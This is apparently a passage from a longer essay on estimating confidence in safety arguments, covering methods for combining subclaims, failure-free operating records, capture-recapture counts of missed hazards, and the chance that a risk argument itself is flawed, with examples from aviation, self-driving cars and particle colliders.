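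Multiplying is still right for some steps. In the template that Barrett and colleagues examined, the developer has to detect a new kind of cyber attack, then revise the safety case, then take the AI system offline, all within a week of the attack. Barrett and colleagues put their confidence in these steps at 48%, 81% and 56%. The sum rule gives zero confidence, because the doubts add up to more than 100%. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that each figure already assumes success in the steps before it, so the product, about 22%, is exact.

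They use the weighted average for an argument that goes hazard by hazard. For the twenty hazards, with equal weights, it gives 0.99, whereas the product is 0.82. If the subclaims are independent, 0.82 is the probability that all twenty hazards are under control, while 0.99 is the probability that one hazard, picked at random, is under control. The average may be useful for deciding where to spend effort, but if the top claim requires every hazard to be under control, the product seems to be the right rule.

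Whichever rule the assessor chooses, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the result by confidence in the side-claim that the subclaims are adequate, so 0.9 confidence in a completeness claim limits the result to at most 0.9. In the example of unreachable code, 90% confidence that testing and static analysis are different enough reduces the result from 99.5% to just under 90%, which is no better than static analysis alone.

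For subclaims that depend on one another in more complex ways, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a Bayesian network, a diagram of which uncertain facts influence which others, with a table of probabilities for each. In their example, an incorrect program passes its tests 33% of the time, largely because the method of judging the tests is poor. If the team starts testing only when the specification looks easy to test against, the figure falls to 13%. They say they plucked the probabilities "from the air", and they value such networks mainly for exploring what depends on what.

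### Twelve methods and some strange results

Many other researchers have proposed ways to calculate confidence. Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve of them in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. They reproduced the inventors' worked examples where they could, then changed the inputs to see whether the answers still made sense. They found implausible results for nine of the methods. Of the other three, two had no worked example that they could reproduce, and the third had an unsuitable one.

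One test of the method varied only the confidence that the list of hazards was complete. The method's inventors had set it at 85%, which gave 89.5% confidence that the system was safe. Raising it to 99.9% gave 90.0%. Cutting it to 0.1% gave 86.4%, so by this method someone almost certain that the hazard analysis was incomplete should still be 86% confident that the system was safe.

With six of the methods, good evidence about some matters could hide bad or missing evidence about others. Graydon and Holloway applied one method to an argument with 21 hazards and got a rating of 0.801 for the support for the top claim. When they made the evidence about one hazard very poor, the rating fell only to 0.765, which was still acceptable. They then described 19 of the well-controlled hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it. The rating fell to 0.079, which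 was unacceptable.

Another method uses a questionnaire to judge whether to trust a hazard log. Its questions include whether the person who checked the log was independent of its author, and whether there is information on the competence of the people involved. Graydon and Holloway imagine two engineers who have long been known to be very bad at their jobs. They work independently, and their records document both their training and their incompetence. The correct answer to every question is yes, so the method could give very high confidence in their log.

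Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their rules avoid such results. In the example about completeness, they multiply 90% confidence in the subclaims by confidence in the list. This gives 76.5% when confidence in the list is 85%, and 0.09% when it is 0.1%. They would have rejected the argument with 0.1% confidence before calculating anything, and they would also expect reviewers to reject a subclaim with very poor evidence.

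Bloomfield and Rushby's reply about splitting hazards is less convincing. Suppose an argument has two subclaims, at 95% and 50%, which average 72.5%. If somebody divides the first into ten subclaims at 95% each, the average rises to 90.9%. They call this contrived, because arguments usually divide in natural places. Their own rule gives a better answer. If the weights reflect risk, the ten new subclaims have to share the weight of the one they replaced, and the average stays at 72.5%. The problem arises only for an assessor who gives every subclaim the same weight, as the examples that Graydon and Holloway studied did with hazards.

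The dispute is partly about whether numbers mislead people more than words do. Graydon and Holloway worry that people trust precise figures more than they should. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a case on each side. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, people interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to its failure. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, engineers worried about seals in cold weather, but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk.

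Only two of the twelve methods came with any empirical support. The inventors of one tested it on 31 master's students, and also used the students' answers to set its parameters. The inventors of the other surveyed 21 safety experts after giving them a presentation. Thirteen agreed that the method would lead to more accurate assessments, but their answers reflect their opinion of the presentation as much as of the method.

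Graydon and Holloway suggest better tests. Different people who apply a method to the same argument should get similar answers, and so should people who apply it to different but acceptable arguments for the same system. Systems with high scores should also have fewer accidents. Researchers could run the first two tests with volunteers and a few example arguments. The third would need a large historical record, which will be hard to compile because accidents are rare and most safety arguments are confidential.

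## Estimating the danger from failures nobody listed

Any score or calculated confidence covers only the doubts that somebody has written down. Operating the system provides evidence about unlisted failure modes as well, because they too have a chance to appear. If a train's doors work all winter, that is some evidence against both the stuck actuator that the engineers listed and the hardened seal that nobody thought of.

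### What a failure-free run shows

If a system fails at a constant but unknown rate of λ failures an hour, the chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) work out what someone who knew nothing else about the system should expect after a failure-free run.

1. They represent ignorance by a flat prior, which gives every possible value of λ the same weight.
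2. They multiply each weight by e^(−λt), the chance of the run that was observed, and rescale so that the weights add up to 1. The new weight is t·e^(−λt), which is very small for high failure rates.
3. For any given λ, the chance of surviving another s hours is e^(−λs). They average this over all values of λ:

P(survive s more hours) = ∫₀^∞ t·e^(−λt)·e^(−λs) dλ = t/(t + s)

If s equals t, the probability is one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a 91% chance of surviving another 100 hours, a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000, and a 10% chance of surviving another 9,000.

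The flat prior is an odd description of ignorance, since it makes a rate between 1,000 and 1,001 failures an hour as plausible as a rate between 0 and 1. Littlewood and Strigini admit that it is rather unrealistic, but they point out that other statistical methods usually give answers within a factor of ten of the flat prior's, unless the observer starts with very strong beliefs. For the most critical systems, a factor of ten makes little practical difference.

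### A billion hours

In civil aviation, the usual target for a catastrophic failure condition is no more than one occurrence per billion flying hours. This is less extreme than it sounds because, according to Littlewood and Strigini, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft at that rate has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

If testing is the only evidence, a system must run for a billion hours (about 115,000 years) without failing to have even a 50% chance of surviving the next billion. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take more than a century. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a target ten times as strict, a one in a billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. If a system only just met that target, 10,000 copies would run for an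 average of 114 years before one failed.

Engineers also repair faults as they find them, but this may not be enough to reach the target, because testing tends to reveal the most active faults first and later repairs then improve reliability less. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the total running time grew nearly twelvefold while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite a study of some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

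Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to a program whose chance of failing on any one input was 98% after the first repair and 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach their target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. A repair can also introduce a new fault, which weakens the evidence from all earlier testing.

Prior knowledge can fill the gap, but it has to supply nearly all the confidence. In another of Littlewood and Strigini's calculations, an observer sees a system run for 1,000 hours without failure and wants to conclude that it has a 50% chance of surviving a million more. Under one prior that leads to this conclusion, the observer must have put the chance at 46% before the test.

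One option is to rely less on the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines for British nuclear plants that did not let anyone assume safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Designers who need more safety than that have to add separate protection. Testing can support a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands, since about 46,000 representative demands without a failure would give 99% confidence in it.

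### Starting with some confidence in the design

Regulators approve airliners without 115,000 years of testing, and the airliners' safety record suggests that this is reasonable. Bloomfield and Rushby explain why by pointing to engineers' confidence, before testing, that a system contains few or no critical faults. A system with no critical faults will not have a critical failure, however long it runs.

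Conservative Bayesian inference lets assessors use this confidence without claiming to know more than they do. In *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) ask the assessor for only one number, p, the probability that the system has no critical fault. Because hardly anyone has the experience to say how often the system would fail if it did have one, Strigini and Povyakalo assume whichever failure probability gives the most pessimistic prediction.

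Suppose that a faulty system would fail on each demand with probability q. After n demands without a failure, the chance of surviving m more is

[p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ]

The most pessimistic q is an intermediate value, at which a fault could easily have stayed hidden so far but will probably cause a failure later. If q were high, a faulty system would almost certainly have failed already, so the clean record would show that this system isn't faulty. If q were low enough, even a faulty system would probably keep running without a failure.

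The table gives results for a prior of 0.95 and a future ten times as long as the past.

| Chance that a faulty system would have survived the past | Chance that it would survive the future | Overall chance of a failure-free future |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Almost none | 99.9% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 97.4% |
| 78% | 9% | 96.4% |
| 95% | 60% | 98.1% |
| 99% | 90% | 99.5% |

The third row is the worst case, so the assessor can claim at least a 96% chance of a failure-free future. With a flat prior and the same test record, the chance would be one in eleven, or 9%. If the future is only as long as the past, the 96% lower bound rises to nearly 99%. As the future gets longer, the bound approaches 95% but never falls below it.

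An assumption that looks cautious can make an assessor overconfident. Strigini and Povyakalo consider an assessor who treats every value of q between 0 and 1 as equally likely if the system is faulty. A faulty system then fails on half its demands on average, so a few successful demands rule out most of the faulty systems the assessor had in mind, and confidence rises much too fast. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) adds that no single prior is the worst for every purpose. For example, the prior that gives the most pessimistic average failure rate is not the one that gives the least confidence that the rate is below some limit.

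After a single critical failure, the probability that the system has no critical fault drops to zero, and the method's prediction loses its support. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this as an advantage, because engineers who see such a failure normally take the product out of service until they understand the failure.

### Where the 0.95 comes from

The bound depends mostly on the assessor's prior. A prior of 95% gives the bound of 96%, while the same record and the same tenfold future period give 85% with a prior of 80%, and 60% with a prior of 50%. The running time adds 1, 5 and 10 percentage points respectively.

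Rushby's prior is the degree of confidence the safety argument gives that the software has no faults. This makes it awkward to use the formula to estimate what the argument missed. If the team overlooked a hazard, the oversight probably made the argument look better than it was, and so inflated the prior. The reasoning isn't completely circular, because the system could have failed in operation regardless of what the argument said. But the operating record can't correct a badly inflated prior until the system has run for a long time.

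Rushby defines a software fault as a departure from the requirements, and he assumes that the requirements are good. A prior that covers unlisted hazards therefore has to include confidence in the requirements, which is usually harder to justify than confidence in the code.

Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two independent sources for the number. An organisation might have a record of similar products, made in the same way, that turned out to be free of faults. Or it might know what proportion of faults its checks usually catch, and use this to estimate how likely it is that none are left.

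Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded in all n of its past uses, and we knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). To reach 0.95 this way, an organisation needs a record of 18 successes and no failures. It also needs to know that each of the 18 products was free of critical faults, which no amount of use can prove, and that the new product is similar enough to them for the record to apply. Littlewood and Strigini ask whether a system that lands an aircraft automatically is similar to one that carries the pilot's commands to the control surfaces by wire, and they know of no measure of similarity that would answer the question.

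Strigini and Povyakalo partly answer the problem of proof by replacing "no faults" with "a failure probability so low that it hardly matters over the period in question", which a long record can support. They acknowledge that few organisations have collected the evidence their approach needs. Rushby (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, proposed testing the theory by experiment. He noted that nobody can judge standards for critical software by counting failures, because such software is supposed to have none.

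### Extending operation in stages

At first, a regulator needs confidence only in a few aircraft for a few months, not in the whole fleet for its lifetime. The experience from those months then supports confidence in a longer period. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that 10,000 hours of testing might be enough to start with, if prior confidence is high.

With a prior of 0.95, 10,000 hours without a critical failure give at least 96% confidence that the next 100,000 will also be free of them. If they are, the total of 110,000 hours gives the same confidence in another 1.1 million, and so on. After five such steps, the total is above a billion hours. If the prior is right, the chance that the system ever has a critical failure is at most 5%, rather than the 18% that would come from compounding a 4% risk over five steps.

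That is still one system in twenty. Rushby makes a similar point about a prior of 0.9. If regulators approve ten types of aircraft on that basis, they may expect one of them to have faults. Starting small makes a fault more likely to appear while few people are exposed, but it doesn't remove the fault. It therefore helps only if somebody stops the whole fleet when the fault appears.

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) applies this reasoning to self-driving vehicles. It calculates a "confidence horizon", the amount of further driving over which the risk of an accident stays below an agreed limit. A larger fleet reaches this horizon sooner. If the horizon is 10,000 hours and each vehicle runs for 1,000 hours a year, ten vehicles will reach it in a year and forty will reach it in three months. A company that quadruples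 its fleet after a good first year may therefore have to review its safety much more often.

Staging can take a very long time when the safety target is demanding. American drivers have about one fatality per 100 million miles. Bishop and colleagues cite a calculation that a self-driving vehicle would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that it is at least as safe. Even an assessor who was already 90% sure that the vehicles were a hundred times safer than the target would need to see 69 million miles without a fatality.

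The same researchers give another example in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (2024). An assessor is 80% confident that a system's chance of an accident is at most one in 100,000 per mission. Because of the remaining 20% doubt, the assessor needs to see 1,000 missions without an accident before believing even that the risk on the next mission is below one in 10,000.

### Two searches and their overlap

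Operating experience only becomes available once a system is running, and some of it may come from accidents. Before then, a team can estimate how many hazards it missed by comparing the results of two searches. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then check how many fish in a second catch have marks.

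Suppose that one team finds 20 hazards and another, working separately, finds 15, of which 10 are on both lists. The second team found 10 of the first team's 20, which suggests that it finds about half of all hazards. If its 15 are half of the total, there are about 30. In general,

estimated total = (number on list A × number on list B) / number on both lists

The two teams found 25 different hazards between them, so about 5 are missing from both lists. This estimate is sensitive to small changes in the overlap between the lists. If the teams had shared 9 hazards instead of 10, the estimate would be about 7, and if they had shared 11, it would be about 3.

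The two hospital teams found 83 failures between them, with 50 on each list and 17 on both. The formula gives a total of about 147, so about 64 would be missing from both lists. This estimate is rough, but comparing the lists directly would only reveal failures that at least one team had found.

The formula assumes that a hazard on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. This is usually false, because some hazards are easier to find. Suppose a system has 20 obvious hazards, each of which a team finds 90% of the time, and 20 obscure ones, each of which it finds 10% of the time. Two teams will each find about 20 hazards and share about 16. The formula gives a total of 25, and the teams have found 24, so they conclude that they have missed one when they have missed 16.

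In this example the teams never spoke to each other and shared no habits of thought. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same effect in programs written by separate teams to do the same job. If one program fails on an input, the input is probably difficult, so the other program is more likely than usual to fail on it too. Shared training and a shared diagram of the system strengthen the effect. A hazard that neither team could find doesn't affect the estimate.

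The formula can also overestimate the total. If one team looks only at hardware and the other only at software, they will find almost no failures in common, and the formula will give an enormous total. Teams should therefore be wary of a high estimate if their methods are very different, and of a low one if they used the same method.

Software engineers have used capture-recapture since the early 1990s to decide whether to inspect a document again. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, Briand, El Emam and colleagues (2000) compared the method's estimates with the actual number of defects. With too few inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough, and the estimates could be much too low. They recommended a version that allows for some defects being harder to find than others. A safety team with only two lists can reasonably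 treat the estimate as a minimum if both searchers worked in the same way. The estimate is then a good reason to keep searching if it is 64 missing failures, but only a weak reason to stop if it is one.

### The kinds seen only once

Once a system is running, we can also use its minor incidents to estimate the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind. We count the kinds that have occurred exactly once and divide by the total number of incidents. I. J. Good published this method in 1953, developing an idea Alan Turing had during their wartime work on codes.

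Suppose a railway has recorded 50 door incidents of 12 kinds, and 4 of those kinds have occurred only once. The chance that the next incident is of a new kind is about 4/50, or 8%. At 25 incidents a year, the railway should expect about two incidents of new kinds next year.

We can see why by treating each of the 50 incidents in turn as the last to happen. It would have been a surprise only if none of the other 49 was of the same kind, which is true for 4 of the 50. There is therefore probably much more to discover when a record is full of single occurrences, and little when everything in it has happened five times.

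In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied this kind of estimate to automated software testing, in which a tool feeds a program enormous numbers of inputs. He treated each input as a specimen and the behaviour it triggers as a species. If few behaviours have appeared only once, the next input is unlikely to trigger a new one, so the tester has a reason to stop whether or not the tool has found a bug.

The estimate depends on how people classify incidents. If the railway's analysts record "sensor fault" separately for every door, they will have more kinds of incident that occurred only once, and the estimate will rise even though the doors are the same. The method also needs incidents. For a new reactor that has had none, the estimate is zero divided by zero, so its designers have to rely on failure-free hours and a prior.

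A railway that already has a hazard list can check it more simply by counting how many recorded incidents are of kinds the list omits. For the hospitals, 9 of the 22 comparable reports (41%) were of unlisted kinds. Because this method counts incidents instead of kinds, a common failure such as a missed dose counts more than a rare one, as it should.

### Changed conditions and rare disasters

All these estimates depend on future conditions being like past ones. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) calculate how much evidence still applies after a modest change. In their example, a self-driving vehicle runs through the winter without a failure, and the assessor wants to make a claim about the summer in the same city. The vehicle is the same, difficult situations are less frequent in summer (9%, against 14% in winter), and the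 assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter.

Even so, in the example, 1,000 clean winter scenarios count for only about as much as 120 summer ones. Further winter driving adds less and less, because it does not reduce the doubt about whether winter resembles summer. The assessor has reason to count the winter evidence because summer conditions are probably easier. For a move from summer to winter, the assessor would have no comparable reason to count the earlier evidence.

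Tests can also be too similar. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers an assessor who isn't sure that test runs are independent. Under the most cautious assumptions, more successes can eventually lower the assessor's confidence that the software is reliable enough. One explanation is that a very long unbroken run may show only that each success makes the next more likely, as when a vehicle drives the same empty road all day.

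Poor records can have a similar effect. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that determines when a vehicle should intervene. If the log records only that the monitor failed, and not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a real danger, even assessors who try to use it cautiously can make dangerously optimistic claims.

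Severity is even harder to estimate, because none of these methods measures it. The railway's 8% is the chance that the next incident is of a new kind, which may be a squeaking hinge or a door that opens at full speed. Two teams may have missed five trivial hazards or one that could kill hundreds of people. Good records of frequent, minor failures show little about rare, serious ones unless both have the same causes. Littlewood and Strigini cite America's Bell telephone switches, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, as evidence that very reliable complex products exist. They note that this was before the large outage of 15 January 1990.

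## The chance that the argument itself is wrong

Any estimate of a failure rate or of missing hazards rests on an argument that may contain a mistake. This matters most when analysts conclude that a disaster is almost impossible, because the chance that they are mistaken may be far larger than the chance of disaster they calculated.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, ask what we should believe after reading a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. This is the probability of the catastrophe *if the report's argument is sound*. If X is the catastrophe and A is the statement that the argument is sound, the report gives P(X | A), but the reader wants

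P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose the argument looks very solid, so the reader thinks there is only one chance in 1,000 that it is flawed. Suppose the reader also thinks that a catastrophe would be unlikely even then, and again puts the chance at one in 1,000. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the second term, which covers the case where the argument is flawed. If the catastrophe happened, the odds would be about 1,000 to 1 that the argument had been flawed. Even a proof that the catastrophe is impossible would remove only the first term, because the proof itself could be flawed.

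The same doubt would change a calculated risk of 10% by only about a hundredth of a percentage point. Whether the analysis is worth doing also depends on the stakes. Ord and colleagues say it is worth doing for an extra one in a million chance of a billion deaths, but not for the same extra chance of a house fire.

Errors in general can make a figure too high as easily as too low, but when the report's figure is one in a billion, almost any other value is higher, so doubt about the argument raises the estimate. If the report had concluded that a disaster was nearly certain, the same doubt would lower the estimate.

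### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws in an argument into flaws in its *theory*, its *model* and its *calculations*. The theory is the general background knowledge, the model applies it to the case, and the calculations produce the answer. To work out whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, for example, astronomers start with a theory of gravity. They build a model from the positions, speeds and masses of the asteroid and the Earth, decide whether to include the other planets, and then calculate whether the two will collide.

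A theory or model only has to be adequate, meaning accurate enough for the question. Newton's theory is adequate for many purposes but not for electrons in an atom. If T, M and C stand for an adequate theory, an adequate model and correct calculations, then

P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

on the assumption that mistakes in calculation are independent of the rest. Suppose the chance of failure is one in 1,000 for the theory, one in 100 for the model and one in 1,000 for the calculations. The argument then has about a 1.2% chance of being flawed, and checking the arithmetic again would hardly reduce it.

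Ord and colleagues give historical examples of each kind. Lord Kelvin used the Earth's heat to calculate that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, but his theory was inadequate because nobody then knew that radioactive decay produces heat. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had the right theory, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7. They predicted 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. In 1999, NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric.

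To estimate how often scientific arguments are flawed, Ord and colleagues start with retractions. Journals in a large biomedical database had retracted about 6 papers in 100,000. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They treat this range as a minimum, since many serious flaws never lead to a retraction. They also cite hospital studies in which staff got the dose wrong about 1–2% of the time, and a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of the statistical results contained errors.

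These rates, all from before 2009, measure different things. Most of the 11% were rounding or copying errors, which seldom overturn a conclusion. If "flawed" means containing any error, P(not A) is high, but P(X | not A) is low because most flawed arguments still reach roughly the right answer. If "flawed" means containing an error that destroys the support for the conclusion, P(not A) is much lower. Either definition works if it is used for both probabilities, but using the first for P(not A) and the second for P(X | not A) exaggerates the risk.

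### Two colliders

Ord and colleagues apply their reasoning to particle colliders, machines that smash particles together at high energies. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened, some people feared it might create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that could convert everything it touched into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars. One influential analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation.

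Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in that analysis. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

The safety argument did turn out to have a flaw. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that if such collisions did destroy planets, only people on the surviving planets could inspect the record. The Earth's survival is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

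When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the flaw, they put the risk of accelerators ending the world below one in a trillion a year, which is lower than the original limit. Experts had missed the flaw, but their conclusion still held. The flaw was an undercutting defeater, meaning that it weakened the argument for the collider's safety without being evidence that the collider was dangerous.

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, raised the fear that it might create a black hole. CERN asked five physicists to review its safety. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, give several arguments, of which three matter most here:

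1. Any microscopic black hole would vanish almost at once through Hawking radiation, a process that physicists widely accept but had never observed.
2. If such black holes were stable, most would carry an electric charge. Cosmic rays would have made them too, and they would have stopped inside the Earth and the Sun, which are both still here.
3. If they were stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to do harm for billions of years or have already destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

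Ord and colleagues praise this approach because each argument covers some of the doubt that the one before leaves. They nevertheless conclude that the safety report should not be the final word. The destruction of the Earth would kill at least 6.5 billion people, the population at the time. If 1,000 expected deaths were the most that anyone would accept, then

P(X | not A) × P(not A) ≤ 1,000 / 6.5 billion ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻⁷

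Even if the argument has only one chance in 10,000 of being flawed, the risk of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues stress that their numbers are only illustrative, but they think assuming a risk that low without a substantive argument would be overly bold.

### What is left when an argument fails

P(X | not A) is the hardest number in the formula to estimate. If the argument fails, the reader has to rely on whatever else is known, so P(X | not A) is about the risk they would have assigned without the argument, unless the flaw is itself a sign of danger. The table shows how much this estimate matters when the calculated risk is one in a billion and the chance of a flaw is one in 1,000.

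| Risk if the argument is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | About 2 in a billion |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

An argument with one chance in 1,000 of being flawed can reduce a reader's estimate of a risk by a factor of about 1,000 at most. A reader who already thought the disaster absurdly unlikely can ignore this limit, but one who thought it had a one in ten chance can lower that estimate only to about one in 10,000, which is still far above one in a billion. Two readers who agree about the quality of a safety report can therefore still disagree about the total risk by a factor of thousands.

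Past experience is a poor guide to the starting figure. Laplace's rule of succession, which Littlewood and Strigini used for methods with a perfect record, puts the chance of another success after n successes at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 50 harmless colliders, it would give a 1 in 52 chance that the next one destroys the Earth. But the rule assumes that we know nothing else, which is far from true of physics. The point about surviving planets also applies, since people can count past colliders only if none has destroyed their world.

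A better method is to ask what else would have to go wrong. "Not A" combines every possible flaw, much as the catch-all hypothesis combines every unlisted hazard, and most of these flaws wouldn't lead to a disaster. Suppose the theory of Hawking radiation is wrong. For a disaster, the LHC would still have to produce black holes, they would have to be neutral, and they would have to grow quickly, even though any similar black holes in nature haven't destroyed the stars we see. If each condition has a one in ten chance, given the ones before it, the risk is one in 1,000, which is just within the 0.15% limit. But this estimate reuses parts of the safety argument, so it doesn't help if the flaw is in one of those parts.

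The most cautious assumption is that P(X | not A) is 1. Four years earlier, Bloomfield and Littlewood divided up the doubt about engineering arguments in the same way and counted a claim as false whenever the assumption behind it was false. This caution is tolerable when a false claim means that a protection system fails slightly more than once in 1,000 demands. When the possible harm is the end of the world, it would rule out every experiment whose safety argument had a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed.

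Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, nearly makes this assumption. He takes error rates of one in ten and one in 100 from other sciences, and argues that the upper bound on the LHC's risk depends mostly on the chance that its safety assessment is flawed. The arithmetic is right, but we can learn very little about the actual risk from an upper bound that high. Johnson warns against confusing an upper bound with an estimate, and says that a flawed assessment would not necessarily make the LHC dangerous.

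He recommends that courts instead look at who carried out an assessment and how many judgements it required. Four of the five physicists who wrote the 2008 report worked at CERN, and Ellis later called such reviews "a foregone conclusion". Physicists had also been wrong in 1999, when they gave an assurance that no collider in the foreseeable future could produce a black hole. In 2001, two teams showed that the LHC might, under certain assumptions. These are good reasons to raise P(not A), but they hardly affect P(X | not A).

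### Doubting the correction

Ord and colleagues accept that their own argument may be flawed. Suppose there is a 90% chance that it is, and that we ought to take the report's one in a billion at face value. The risk is then

0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁷

which is still about a hundred times the report's figure.

A critic could doubt this result too, then doubt the next one, and so on. There is no reason to think that every new doubt would support the report's figure, since the reader may equally have trusted the argument too much. If each new doubt did have a 90% chance of restoring that figure, two more rounds would bring the risk down to about two in a billion.

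The reader can include such doubts in the original estimate. If the chance of a flaw is equally likely to be one in 100 or one in 10,000, the reader should use the average, about one in 200. Suppose instead that the reader has settled on one in 1,000, but sees a one in 1,000 chance that this estimate is completely wrong and the argument is certainly flawed. The chance of a flaw then rises to about one in 500. This correction only doubles the risk, whereas the first multiplied it by a thousand. The doubts may never end, but they soon make little difference because the numbers being corrected are no longer tiny.

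### Pencils and dragons

Another objection is that this reasoning would prohibit everything, because nobody can prove beyond all doubt that even dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do this, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the two risks cancel out.

A physicist made a similar objection about the LHC when he told *The New York Times* that there was a minuscule probability of it making dragons that would eat us. Quantum mechanics allows a tiny chance of almost anything. Johnson calls the physicist's remark a straw man, because the critics were worried about something that published theories said the LHC in particular might produce. He adds that a defender of tobacco could just as truthfully say that cigarettes have a quantum chance of turning into dynamite.

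So the formula doesn't justify alarm without a specific reason to think an action is riskier than its alternative. It also doesn't make every small probability suspect. Ord and colleagues note that running a lottery requires correctly predicting probabilities below one in a million.

A harder version of the objection, known as Pascal's mugging, is that someone can make any far-fetched danger seem important by claiming a large enough harm. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the objection isn't relevant to AI because the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. That answers the objection for AI if those claims deserve to be taken seriously, but not for dangers whose claimed probability really is tiny. Claiming a greater harm doesn't make a story more believable, but its probability may not fall as fast as the claimed harm grows. The formula can't settle how much anyone should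 sacrifice to avoid a very small chance of an enormous loss.

### A second argument for the same claim

The main remedy is to support the claim with a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. If each has one chance in 1,000 of being flawed and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the risk of disaster when both are flawed is still one in 1,000, the second term of the formula falls from one in a million to one in a billion.

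Bloomfield and Littlewood calculated how much confidence arguments give when they are not fully independent. In their example, two arguments support the same claim, each resting on a set of tests and an assumption. Each argument leaves a 10% doubt even if its assumption is true, and each assumption has a 10% chance of being false. One argument alone gives 81% confidence. With two, the confidence depends on how likely it is that both assumptions are false.

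| Chance that both assumptions are false | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| 1% | 89.1% |
| 5% | 85.5% |
| 10% | 81% |

In the last row, the two assumptions are always true or false together, so the second argument adds nothing. Even in the first row, confidence stays below 90%, because Bloomfield and Littlewood cautiously assume that two valid arguments are no better than one. They also combine tests with a mathematical proof. If the assumptions are independent and each still has a 10% chance of being false, this raises confidence to 98.1%, compared with 81% from the tests alone and 90% from the proof alone.

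Bloomfield and Littlewood doubt that assumptions will often be independent. A team that finds one of its assumptions false has learned that it doesn't understand the system very well, which is a reason to doubt its other assumptions. They also cite research showing that physicists measuring constants such as the speed of light overstated their accuracy for over a century, even though rival groups around the world were checking one another's work.

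Repeated reviews can also miss the same error. Johnson describes a magnet for the LHC that exploded during a test in 2007. Its designers had overlooked a simple balance of forces, and so had the reviewers in four engineering reviews between 1998 and 2002.

### The floor under a shared assumption

Suppose two arguments for a claim both assume that the specification is correct, and there is a 5% chance that it isn't. If it is wrong, both arguments fail, so the chance that both fail can't be less than 5%. Suppose each argument also has a separate 10% chance of failing when the specification is correct. Then

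chance that both fail = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0595

Each argument alone has a 14.5% chance of failing. Someone who overlooked the shared assumption would multiply 14.5% by itself and get 2.1%, which is about a third of the true figure. The error gets worse with more arguments of the same kind.

| Number of arguments | Chance that all fail, if they were independent | Chance that all fail, with the shared assumption |
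|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 2.1% | 6.0% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 5.1% |
| 10 | Almost 0 | 5.0% |

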